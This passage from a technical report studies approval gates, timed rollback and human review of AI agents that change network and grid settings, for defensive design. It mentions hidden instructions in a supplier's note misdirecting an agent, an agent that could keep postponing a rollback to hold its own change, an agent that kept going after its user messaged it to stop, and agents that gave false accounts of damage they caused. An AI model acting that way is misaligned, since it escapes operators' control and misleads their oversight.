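With the whole layer removed, the same model executed all 45 gated runs without approval, and only 39.2 percent of its answers had every number supported. The unapproved runs were almost inevitable, since nothing else could stop a proposal from being executed. In a more informative test, Mylonas and colleagues kept the gate but replaced the language model with a simple rule-based program. All four rules still held, but success fell to 82.2 percent. The gate therefore enforces the rules without relying on the language model, which raises the success rate. The checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while the model took almost two seconds.

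A script, not a person, played the operator in these tests. It approved the agent's proposals and checked that the approved call was the one that ran. The results show that a gated call waits for approval, but not whether an operator would approve the right calls. Mylonas and colleagues plan a study with operators. They assume that attackers can't alter the gate, so a utility has to protect the gate's software and passwords as carefully as the rest of its control system.

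Three of the 60 proposals in the ordinary approval tasks named one line when the task had asked for two. The gate held all three but couldn't correct them, because it compares a call with its token, and both named the same single line. An operator who approved one would have received an accurate simulation of a one-line outage instead of the two-line outage she had asked about, probably with milder results. If the approval prompt shows her original words next to the call's arguments, she can check that the number of lines matches.

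### Approving the exact change that will run

A router configuration is much longer than a list of two lines, and a person approves it at one moment while software installs it at another. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore identify the approved version by its hash, a short code calculated from the whole text, which in practice changes if anyone alters a single character. Before the adapter acts, four conditions must hold:

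- The steps that led to the action include the approval that the rules require for that path.
- The approval was made under the version of the rules in force when the transaction began.
- The hash of the change about to run matches the hash in the approval record.
- If an earlier decision or an automatic rule replaces a fresh human decision, it meets the conditions for doing so and creates a new record of its own.

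The record also helps if the connection fails. Suppose the controller moves 5 Gb/s of traffic, but its reply gets lost. An adapter that simply tried again might move another 5 Gb/s. Bindschaedler and colleagues attach the same identifier to both attempts, so a controller designed to recognise it will make the change only once.

The researchers tested the design by rebuilding approval records from 271,035 public examples of code review, translation and writing assistance. This shows such records are feasible, but none of the examples involves a network, and the researchers did not compare the design with an approval system in use.

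Matching hashes also don't show whether the network has changed since the engineer read the loads, so the adapter should recalculate the loads from fresh readings just before sending the change.

An agent can do exactly what a user approved and still cause harm that builds up over several steps. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note misdirect the agent, which then asks to send a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so an approval prompt that shows only this call gives the user no reason to object.

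On the network, an agent could add a clinic's addresses to group 4 in one approved step and reroute group 4 in the next. The proposed remedy is to keep a trusted record of where each file or list came from, without relying on the agent's own account, and to describe the consequence in the approval prompt. An engineer would learn much more from "This moves the clinic's traffic to C" than from "Apply policy to group 4".

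### Editing, deferring and taking over

The simplest approval prompt offers only yes and no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds this kind of prompt in products such as ChatGPT Actions, and finds that other products let administrators choose whether to allow an action, warn about it, require stronger authentication or deny it. An engineer who controls a network needs at least three more choices.

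**Edit.** An edited plan needs fresh checks, and its old approval token must stop working. In the Greek system, a token is valid only for the arguments it was issued with, so changing them invalidates it. Bindschaedler and colleagues store hashes of the original, the edit and the result, so an investigator can tell which lines came from the agent and which from the engineer. The adapter accepts only the result.

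**Defer.** An engineer may need an hour to reach the repair crew before deciding. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the pending call with its exact parameters and gives the agent a reference number. The agent can do other work, and the call resumes unchanged once someone approves it. This prevents the agent from altering the plan while it waits, but makes the fresh load calculation before execution more important. The agent needs to treat the change as undecided, or it may base its next plan on a route that doesn't exist yet.

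**Taking over** means that the engineer stops the agent and does the work herself. Yue's attempts to stop her agent by message show that the stop control must not depend on the agent reading anything. It should withdraw the agent's access, cancel every unused token and pause the adapter. The engineer then needs a list of the steps that have already run, because she may be taking over a half-finished change. In a grid, she also needs to know whether the sequence has reached one of its marked stopping points.

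### Timed rollback

With some changes, an engineer can only be sure of the effect after seeing it on the live network. Many routers let her make such a change provisionally. They support NETCONF, a standard protocol through which software reads and changes a router's settings, and an optional feature of it called confirmed commit. Enns (2011), in *NETCONF Protocol*, sets out how it works:

1. The software prepares the new settings in a candidate configuration, a working copy that has no effect on traffic.

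2. It sends a confirmed commit. The router starts to use the new settings and starts a timer, which runs for 600 seconds (10 minutes) by default.

3. If a second, confirming commit arrives in time, the change stays.

4. If none arrives, the router restores the previous settings by itself.

The term "confirmed commit" is misleading because, as RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013) clarifies, someone still has to confirm the commit. An engineer who finds the term in a log shouldn't assume that the change is permanent. Once the confirming commit succeeds, this mechanism can no longer reverse the change.

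The feature is most valuable when a bad change cuts the engineer's own connection to the router. She can't send a correction, but the router restores the old settings when the time runs out. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* recommends the feature for checking that a change doesn't block management access.

The router also restores the old settings if it reboots or if the session that sent the change ends. An engineer who takes over can therefore undo the change by ending that session or sending a cancel command. The software can instead set the router not to roll back immediately if the session is lost, and anyone with the right token can then confirm the provisional change from another session. This suits an approval step in which the gate sends the change and the engineer confirms it later, as long as the agent never gets the token.

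Several details of the standard could defeat the purpose:

- Software can postpone the rollback indefinitely by sending another confirmed commit before each deadline. An agent with that right could keep its own change in place without anyone's consent.
- The confirming commit may contain further changes. The engineer could test one configuration and make a different one permanent, so the gate should compare the two before it confirms.
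- Several people may share the candidate configuration, and a rollback can then remove a colleague's change as well. Enns strongly advises locking the configuration first, although this keeps colleagues from making urgent changes in the meantime.

An agent gets this protection only if its changes go through the protocol. Production systems typically send changes this way, according to *Config But Verify! ReGeNet* (2026). ReGeNet, a research system built on language models, generates command-line text, and the paper leaves full use of NETCONF to future work.

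A timed rollback can't replace approval beforehand, because a bad change can affect customers for up to ten minutes before the router reverses it. It is also unsuitable for much of the work on a power grid. A switch that returned to its old position after ten minutes could re-energize a line while a crew was working on it.

### When nobody answers

A request will eventually arrive while the engineer is dealing with another fault. In *ClawGuard* (2026), a security system for agents that use tools, a doubtful call waits in a queue until the user decides or a time limit passes. If nobody answers, the software blocks the call and logs it, as if the user had refused. The Greek system's tokens also expire if nobody uses them, and a router returns to its old settings if nobody confirms a change. In all three cases, when nobody responds, the system stays in or returns to the state it was in before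 the agent's proposal.

Leaving the network unchanged when a request expires is the right default for most changes, but the existing state may have problems of its own. The gate should therefore alert a second person when a request expires, and the operator should have a pre-approved response ready for faults that can't wait. The gate shouldn't let the agent keep resubmitting the same request until somebody gives in.

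The timeline below applies these rules to the plan that moves group 4's 20 Gb/s to the path through C, assuming that evening traffic stays constant. The plan includes 15 minutes of monitoring, and the router's default 10-minute timer would reverse the change before the monitoring ended. The gate therefore sets the timer to 20 minutes. It must repeat that value with every portion, because the router would otherwise return to the default.

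| Time | What happens | Load on A–B, Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| 19:40 | The plan passes its checks. The gate issues a token valid for five minutes and alerts the engineer on duty | 92 |
| 19:45 | Nobody has answered. The token expires, and the gate logs this and alerts a second engineer | 92 |
| 19:46 | The gate repeats the checks on fresh readings and issues a new token | 92 |
| 19:50 | The second engineer has phoned the repair crew and changes the end time from midnight to 21:30. Her edit cancels the token. The gate checks the edited plan and issues another | 92 |
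| 19:51 | She approves. The gate locks the configuration and moves the first 5 Gb/s with a confirmed commit | 87 |
| 19:53 to 19:57 | The gate moves three more portions, two minutes apart. Each one restarts the timer | 72 |
| 20:12 | The monitoring ends. C–B carries 78 Gb/s, and test calls connect | 72 |
| 20:13 | She confirms, and the gate makes the change permanent and releases the lock | 72 |
| 21:30 | The scheduler restores the old policy, half an hour before the crew disconnects C–B | 92 |

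If nobody had answered the second alert either, A–B would have stayed at 92 Gb/s, over the company's limit but within the link's capacity. If the engineer had approved the plan and then lost her connection, router A would have restored the old policy at 20:17, 20 minutes after the last portion. It would have reversed all four portions, because rolling back a series of unconfirmed commits restores the state before the first.

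After 20:13 the router's timer no longer offers protection, so the return to the old policy at 21:30 depends entirely on the scheduler in the central controller. If the scheduler fails, group 4 will lose its path when the crew disconnects C–B at 22:00. The gate should therefore check at 21:31 that the old policy is back, and call the engineer if it isn't.

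## How well human reviewers catch bad plans

In the rerouting example, router A stays unchanged until an engineer approves the plan, but she may still approve a bad one. In recent experiments, people who reviewed agents' work missed or approved between 40 and 86 percent of what they should have stopped. Few of them were engineers and none was working on a live network, so interpreting these figures requires knowing who took part and what they were judging.

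### Three ways to ask for permission

In August 2026, Yan compared three permission designs in a study of 113 people from the United States who don't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions in a day of email, travel and banking. Eleven were needed for the tasks the person had been given. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. All participants saw the same plain description of each action.

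The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a language model let some actions run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

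| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than those with the model. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let nearly all the necessary actions run.

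The rules stopped few overreach actions because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions the group faced, the rules blocked 31, let 15 run automatically and sent 199 to participants as requests. Participants denied 66 of these requests and approved 133, so 148 overreach actions ran in total.

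The high approval rate in the third group is partly a selection effect, because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no requests from it. But that can't explain the whole result, because when all seven actions are counted for every participant, 60 percent of the overreaching actions ran in the third group, compared with 40 percent in the first. Yan also added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was slightly larger among those assigned at random.

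Yan's experiment doesn't show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt the rules already protected them. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling didn't indicate how much overreach they blocked. People in the third group also approved 24 of 56 actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take.

These participants don't resemble control-room staff much. They spent about 11 minutes on a simulation with nothing at stake, and those who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. Some of the assistant's overreach was also arguably helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. An engineer would probably be stricter about an unrequested change to a router.

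Two of the findings still matter for a network. The model in the second group referred every case of overreach to human reviewers, who approved almost half of them, so a filter that finds every bad action doesn't help much if the reviewer then approves it. An "ask" rule also doesn't protect anything by itself. If an operator already knows that hospital traffic must stay on its current path, the gate should refuse any plan that moves it instead of asking the engineer on duty.

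### One dangerous command in a long session

More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach. In practice, an engineer is more likely to see one bad request among many good ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested this situation. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it.

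The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain all of that decline. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the late requests may have gone to less careful testers. Even the exhausted reviewer in Turan's simulation catches more than these testers did early in a session.

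Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Having a person review the commands it allowed would have raised that only to 89.6 percent, because the testers refused just six of them.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so they had less reason to read carefully than an engineer who will have to answer for an outage. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which surely includes routers carrying emergency calls.

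### Faults that pass the automatic checks

Once automatic checks have filtered out the obvious mistakes, the remaining bad plans look fine. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with 36 people whose knowledge of Python programming ranged from basic to advanced. Each did six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the last two, it contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks.

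Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They still fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer would therefore learn very little from an approval form that asks engineers how confident they are.

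The time people spent on a task was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although part of the difference must be the time it takes to repair a defect. Skill seems to have helped too. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39 percent and beginners 17 percent, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

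A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the researchers found no difference when they compared all the silent defects before a visible failure with all those after one. If the pattern is real, an engineer who catches a bad plan may soon become less careful again.

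Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51 percent in the last three, after seeing how their first solutions performed. Practice may explain some of the gain, but telling reviewers what they missed takes little effort and is worth trying.

These programmers are closer to network engineers than Yan's participants are, since they judged technical work against written requirements with the help of automatic checks. An engineer's task is harder in one respect, because the task description in this study included all the requirements, while the insurer's contract in the earlier example was not written down anywhere the engineer would normally look.

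### What people do at work

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle requests from the agents they use at work. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe their own habits favorably, so the true figures may be worse.

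About 77 percent of the practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 64 percent said the same of unexpected requests. This is sensible, but they could miss a request that only looks familiar, such as the usual reroute of group 4 after someone has added a clinic to the group.

These participants are working professionals describing real agents, so they are better stand-ins for engineers than people in a simulation. But coding mistakes usually have lower stakes, since most take the programmer an afternoon to fix and some can't hurt anyone else.

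Usage data agree with the survey. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, and Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are for harmless commands. Yet the same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits for approval. People may find it easier to object to a plan, which concerns goals they understand, than to a single command. However, a user may reject a plan only because she wants something different, and most people in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment trusted flawed plans.

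Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, looked at what happens when review fails. They analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that overwrote, deleted or leaked files, or had a weakness that could lead to this. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent did ask, but the request showed a command and not its effect. (A report can fall into both groups.)

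A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but the person who approves it authorises whatever the script contains. Even a careful reader could not judge that request from the prompt. Public reports come from people who chose to complain, so we can't use them to estimate how often review fails. But they suggest that some failures we might blame on the reviewer are the fault of whoever designed the prompt.

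### Would network and grid engineers do better?

Experts may be less prone to automation bias when they review work in their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that didn't. All four of the latter had experts doing tasks from their own work, while many of the others used online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also criticises research on reliance for depending on lay users, and reports that about a third of the studies it reviewed used a simulated AI instead of a real one.

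But expertise is no guarantee. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly:

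| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. Reading a mammogram takes judgement, so an engineer who can look up the true load on a link has an advantage over a radiologist. The order of events should still worry operators, because a pilot project in which an agent performs well for its first few weeks gives staff the same early experience as the first ten suggestions gave the radiologists.

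Reviewers can also reject sound plans. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Participants received advice on decisions rather than a stream of approval requests, which may be why they were more sceptical. Rejecting a sound plan can leave a network link congested, so a test of reviewers has to count false rejections as well as unsafe approvals.

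There is little direct evidence on the people who do this work. The SpecLens study included 15 professional network operators, but they judged short lists of edits with no agent waiting for an answer. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) tested participants in a setting close to a control room, a chemical plant simulator with alarms and written procedures. One group had an AI that diagnosed coming failures and suggested exact controller values. Like power grid operators, process plant operators work from alarms and must act on physical equipment in time.

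The gap may exist partly because few control rooms have had such tools for long. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support for transmission grid operators as still at an early stage. Its example, GridOptions, is already in use in one control room. The tool suggests several plans for relieving an overloaded line, and operators choose among them. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) calls for studies with practitioners before agents for grid studies go into operation.

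People sometimes stop an agent in time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 test in which a human reviewer refused a harmful change that an agent had proposed.

### Why reviewers miss bad plans

Most of the explanations are much older than language models. Researchers in aviation described automation bias decades ago. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that divides this bias into omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't detect it, and commission errors, where a person follows the system's advice although it is wrong. The engineer makes an omission error if she never asks about the repair crew because every check on her screen is green, and a commission error if she approves the midnight end time even though a colleague has told her about the crew.

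Machine checks reduce the number of bad plans, but they may also make omission errors more likely, because reviewers can take a list of passed tests as a reason to stop looking. The silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues had passed such checks. The approval screen can reduce this risk a little by listing what the checks did not cover, such as contracts and maintenance work.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. A reviewer may be tired, in which case a break will help, or she may have learned from hundreds of harmless requests that reading them is a waste of time, a belief that rest won't change. One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all looked alike. To fix this second problem, the operator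 has to cut the number of harmless requests or make the dangerous ones look different.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise, but they still have to take over when it fails, which tends to be when the work is hardest. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that Bainbridge used power grids as an opening example. They work at RTE, the French transmission grid operator, and count over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks of an AI assistant in a control room.

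At the time of the research, grid operators mostly looked for solutions by hand and then tested them in a simulator. This is partly how they learn the way their section of the grid behaves, and learning another section as well can take months. An agent that proposes solutions takes over the work that teaches operators to recognise bad ones. This would matter less if reviewing took less skill than planning, but among the programmers studied, the most skilled caught the most silent defects.

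Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They make a convincing case that this is a risk, but the evidence that language models cause such losses is still early. Some of it comes from recordings of brain activity in people writing essays, whose task is very different from that of an operator who has run the same grid for twenty years.

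Time pressure discourages thorough review. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that, with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing and just test whether it worked. Even small amounts of effort matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. On many approval screens, "approve" takes one click, while "modify" opens a form. An engineer with four other alarms waiting will notice the extra work, so rejecting or deferring a plan should be as quick as accepting it.

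Finally, the reviewer often has only the agent's own account to go on. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, where the agent's reaction to the damage was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent of cases and gave a false account in 11 percent. Rest and closer attention won't help an engineer who has no second source to check a false account against.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

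Mitchell and colleagues' position paper lists many ways to support reviewers and gives reasons for them, but reports no trials of its own. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, describes how researchers tested some related measures in flight simulators long before LLM agents existed.

| Remedy | What it could mean for the engineer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | She answers for the accuracy of her decisions | Reduced automation bias in a flight simulator |
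| Instruction | She learns about automation bias and how to verify a plan | Improved performance in a flight simulator |
| Deciding in pairs | A colleague reviews the plan with her | No better than one person in a flight simulator |
| Judging first | She records her own view before she sees the agent's plan | Early evidence of less over-reliance, but people may dislike it |
| Role separation | She doesn't benefit when the plan goes ahead | Reasons only, in Mitchell and colleagues |
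| Rotation and breaks | She alternates between reviewing plans and other work | Reasons only, in the same paper |
| Practice without AI | She regularly solves a congestion problem by hand | Reasons only; Marot and colleagues also recommend it |

In the simulator, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people who decided alone. This is the most uncomfortable result, because requiring two signatures is such a common safeguard. A second approval can probably still help when the second person has different information. Two pilots in a cockpit can easily share a mistake because they read the same instruments, but the crew leader beside a power line has information that the control-room operator lacks.

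Role separation means that the person who approves a plan doesn't gain from its approval. In Yan's study and in the coding studies, the reviewer was also the user who wanted the job done. A network engineer is in the same position if she asked the agent for the plan, or if her team has to meet a target for closed tickets. A large operator can have someone outside that team review the plan. A small utility with one engineer on the night shift can't do this, but it can at least stop rewarding her for the number of requests she clears.

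Rotation would help with tiredness and skill if the engineer spent part of her time planning changes herself. It should do less for habituation, since the requests will look just as familiar when she returns. Practice without AI is easier to justify for power grids, where operators already train on simulators and would only have to do some of the exercises with the agent switched off. This practice takes staff time, and it may be years before anyone can tell whether it preserved a skill that would otherwise have faded.

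Having reviewers make their own judgment first takes little effort, so operators could try it now. Before the screen shows the agent's plan for the congested link, the engineer could write down which traffic she would move and what load she expects on C–B. If she expects 95 Gb/s and the agent reports 78, she has a specific question to answer before she approves the plan. This would be impractical for a hundred routine requests a day, so it is better suited to the few plans that could cut off many customers.

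Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the reviewers, for example by tracking whether they spend less time on each request while approving just as many. The difference in review time that Dissanayake and colleagues measured makes this approach plausible. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people work towards it. An engineer who knows that her manager tracks review time can leave a plan open without reading it. Seeding plans with errors is a more direct check because it shows whether she catches them.

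Other remedies change what the reviewer has to judge. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds all of an agent's changes in a separate layer. The user sees which files have changed and can keep or discard the changes, instead of approving each command in advance. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of the 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the harmful changes stayed in the separate layer, where a person could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

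This lets a reviewer make one well-informed decision instead of many uninformed ones, although she still has to spot the harm in those three cases. For a router, the closest equivalent is a candidate configuration shown with its calculated effects. Grid operators can't hold the closing of a real switch in a separate layer, so they would have to review results from a digital twin, including any errors the twin contains.

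## Testing a human-in-the-loop design

An operator has to measure for itself how often its engineers catch bad plans, because published experiments used different staff, screens and agents. It can do most of this testing before the agent changes anything on a live network. It makes sense to test one part of the system at a time, so that engineers can tell which part failed to stop a bad plan.

| Stage | What happens | What to measure |
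|---|---|---|
| 1. Define unsafe outcomes | Engineers write down which results count as failures | How often two engineers classify the same result alike |
| 2. Build the cases | They prepare plans with a correct answer that the agent, the gate and the reviewer can't see | Number of safe and unsafe plans of each kind |
| 3. Gate alone | The software judges every plan | Unsafe-approval rate, false-rejection rate |
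| 4. Reviewer alone | Engineers judge the same plans without the gate's verdict | The same two rates, time to decide |
| 5. Both together | Engineers see the plans that passed the gate, with its verdict | The same rates for the whole system, time to decide, override rate, share of overrides that were right |
| 6. Beside live operations | The agent proposes and engineers decide, but no command runs | The stage 5 measures, plus requests per shift and workload |

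### Unsafe outcomes and hidden answers

The definition of failure should describe the state of the network. In the rerouting example, a plan could count as unsafe if it pushes any link above 80 Gb/s, moves hospital or emergency traffic, or leaves customers without a path during the repair. The definition has to cover every step of the plan as well as the final state.

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of this kind for a simulated nuclear control room. A run fails when the plant loses one of six safety functions, so nobody has to judge whether an agent's messages sounded dangerous.

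The hidden answer should come from a separate model of the network, like the one Xia's hidden scorer used. It should also include facts that appear in no database, because reviewers are there partly to find those. A good set of cases contains:

- safe plans, including some that look unusual
- unsafe plans that the gate should catch, such as one that overloads C–B
- unsafe plans that only a person can catch, such as one that ignores the repair crew, where a phone call would reveal the problem
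- plans based on wrong data, such as an hour-old reading

Agents' real mistakes are a good source of test cases. Mylonas and colleagues found that, of the Greek grid system's 11 wrong choices of data or arguments, five involved a data series similar to the right one, three the wrong hour, two the wrong day and one the wrong number of records. An engineer inventing faults might think of an overload but not of a simulation run for 17:00 instead of 18:00.

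Engineers should tune the gate on half of the cases and report its results on the other half. Xia did this and found that gates tuned to reject 10 percent of safe requests rejected 15 to 18 percent of the safe requests in the other half. An operator that reported only the 10 percent figure would have underestimated how often its staff would have to override the gate to approve a safe plan.

### Testing the gate and the reviewer separately

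A gate can reach an unsafe-approval rate of zero by rejecting everything, so two gates can be compared only at the same false-rejection rate. Engineers also need to confirm that each planted fault reached the system. Mylonas and colleagues don't score a run if the planted fault never appeared in it, so a gate gets no credit for stopping a fault that didn't occur.

For the reviewer's test, engineers use their normal screen and may phone colleagues, but don't see the gate's verdict. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) offers one possible design, in which 92 people trained in chemical engineering worked in a simulated control room. They were divided into four equal groups, ranging from a baseline without organised alarms to a group with AI support. Using separate groups prevents people from carrying what they learn under one condition into the next.

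A utility with a dozen control-room engineers has too few to fill four groups, but it can have each engineer work under both conditions, as the SpecLens study did, and vary the order. Mylonas and colleagues plan a study like this for the Greek system, comparing work on the ordinary dashboard with work supported by the assistant. They want to measure speed, errors and trust, and whether operators notice when the assistant has read the wrong source.

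Decision time runs from when a request appears until the engineer approves, changes, rejects or defers it. Some decisions can take too long even when the average is short. If an engineer has five minutes to act on an overloaded line and one decision in ten takes longer, the operator needs a pre-approved response for those cases, even if the average is two minutes.

The override rate is the share of the agent's proposals that a person stops or changes. If an engineer overrides 40 plans and only ten were unsafe, then 25 percent of her overrides were right, and the other 30 overrides delayed or altered sound plans. Her edited versions need scoring too, because she may have fixed one fault and added another.

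Some overrides will be hard to score. Two engineers can judge these separately, without knowing whether the agent or a person wrote each version. Mylonas and colleagues similarly had two judges assess ambiguous answers without knowing which system had produced each one.

### When the reviewer relies on the gate

Testing the gate and the reviewer separately and multiplying their error rates may underestimate how often both fail at once. Xia points out that in experiments with software that separate teams had written for the same task, the versions failed together more often than they would have by chance.

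In an illustrative example, an agent proposes 1,000 plans, of which 50 are unsafe. The gate passes 20 percent of the unsafe plans and rejects 4 percent of the safe ones. Working alone, the reviewer approves 30 percent of the unsafe plans and rejects 5 percent of the safe ones.

If they err independently, the number of unsafe plans that run is

50 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 3

Now suppose that the reviewer relaxes when she sees that a plan has passed the gate. She approves 80 percent of the unsafe plans that reach her and rejects only 2 percent of the safe ones:

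50 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 8

| Illustrative figures for 1,000 plans | Errors are independent | Reviewer relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans that pass the gate | 10 | 10 |
| Unsafe plans that run | 3 | 8 |
| Safe plans that pass the gate | 912 | 912 |
| Safe plans the reviewer rejects | 46 | 18 |
| Reviewer's approval rate | 94% | 98% |

The relaxed reviewer lets almost three times as many unsafe plans run, yet she would look better in a monthly report because she blocks fewer sound plans and probably works faster.

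A weak gate could make the system less safe. Without a gate, the careful reviewer would let 15 of the 50 unsafe plans run. If a gate passed 40 percent of them and she checked less carefully, as before, 16 would run.

Reviewers can also miss the same faulty plans as the gate because those plans are harder to judge, even if the reviewers haven't relaxed. To find out which is happening, the operator can show reviewers plans that passed the gate, with and without its verdict. If they catch more faulty plans without the verdict, the screen should hide it until they have recorded their own view. If they miss just as many, they probably need better information, such as a second source for the load on C–B.

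### Why the approval rate is a poor measure

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's figures. A control room with the same rate could be in excellent shape or in serious trouble. Take two invented control rooms that each approve 970 of 1,000 plans:

| | First control room | Second control room |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans proposed | 30 | 100 |
| Plans rejected | The 30 unsafe ones | 30, almost at random |
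| Unsafe plans stopped | 30 | About 3 |
| Unsafe plans that run | 0 | About 97 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

A high approval rate is consistent with a good agent and careful reviewers, but also with a poor agent and careless reviewers, because the rate depends on how many of the plans were bad. The operator usually doesn't know that number.

Seeded errors solve this problem. They are faults that the operator deliberately places in some plans, so it knows how many there are. If each control room receives 40, the first might catch 36. The second, which still rejects about 3 percent of all plans, would catch one or two.

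Seeded errors also let testers estimate roughly how many real faults reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 40 seeded errors, or 75 percent, and reject 12 real plans that prove to be unsafe. If they catch real faults at the same rate, there were 12 / 0.75 = 16 unsafe plans, so about four ran.

With only 40 seeded errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 59 to 87 percent, so the number of missed plans could be between about two and eight. This estimate also assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, and it is too low if they are easier.

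### How to seed errors safely

An operator could add seeded errors to a working approval queue as follows:

1. **Change one detail of a real plan.** For example, move its end time past the arrival of the repair crew, or add a clinic's addresses to group 4. The fault should be one that the gate really passes, because reviewers will rarely see the others in practice.

2. **Make sure the plan can't run.** Approving it must not create a valid token, and the software that sends commands must refuse it anyway. The operator should test this on an isolated copy of the network first.

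3. **Tell the reviewer the result straight away.** The original plan then goes back into the queue. Feedback of this kind may have helped the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

4. **Pause during emergencies.** A planted fault should never take an engineer's attention away from a real one.

Staff should know that the operator inserts errors on purpose, but not when. It is better to report results by team than by person, and to use them to improve the screen and the workload. Otherwise engineers may reject anything unusual to protect their scores, so the test also has to count false rejections.

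Seeded errors need to be rare, because if every fifth plan contains one, reviewers will look harder than they would on a normal shift. Anthropic's testers, who each saw a single dangerous command, did much worse than the people in Yan's study, where overreach was common. Rarity may partly explain the gap, although the two studies differed in many other ways.

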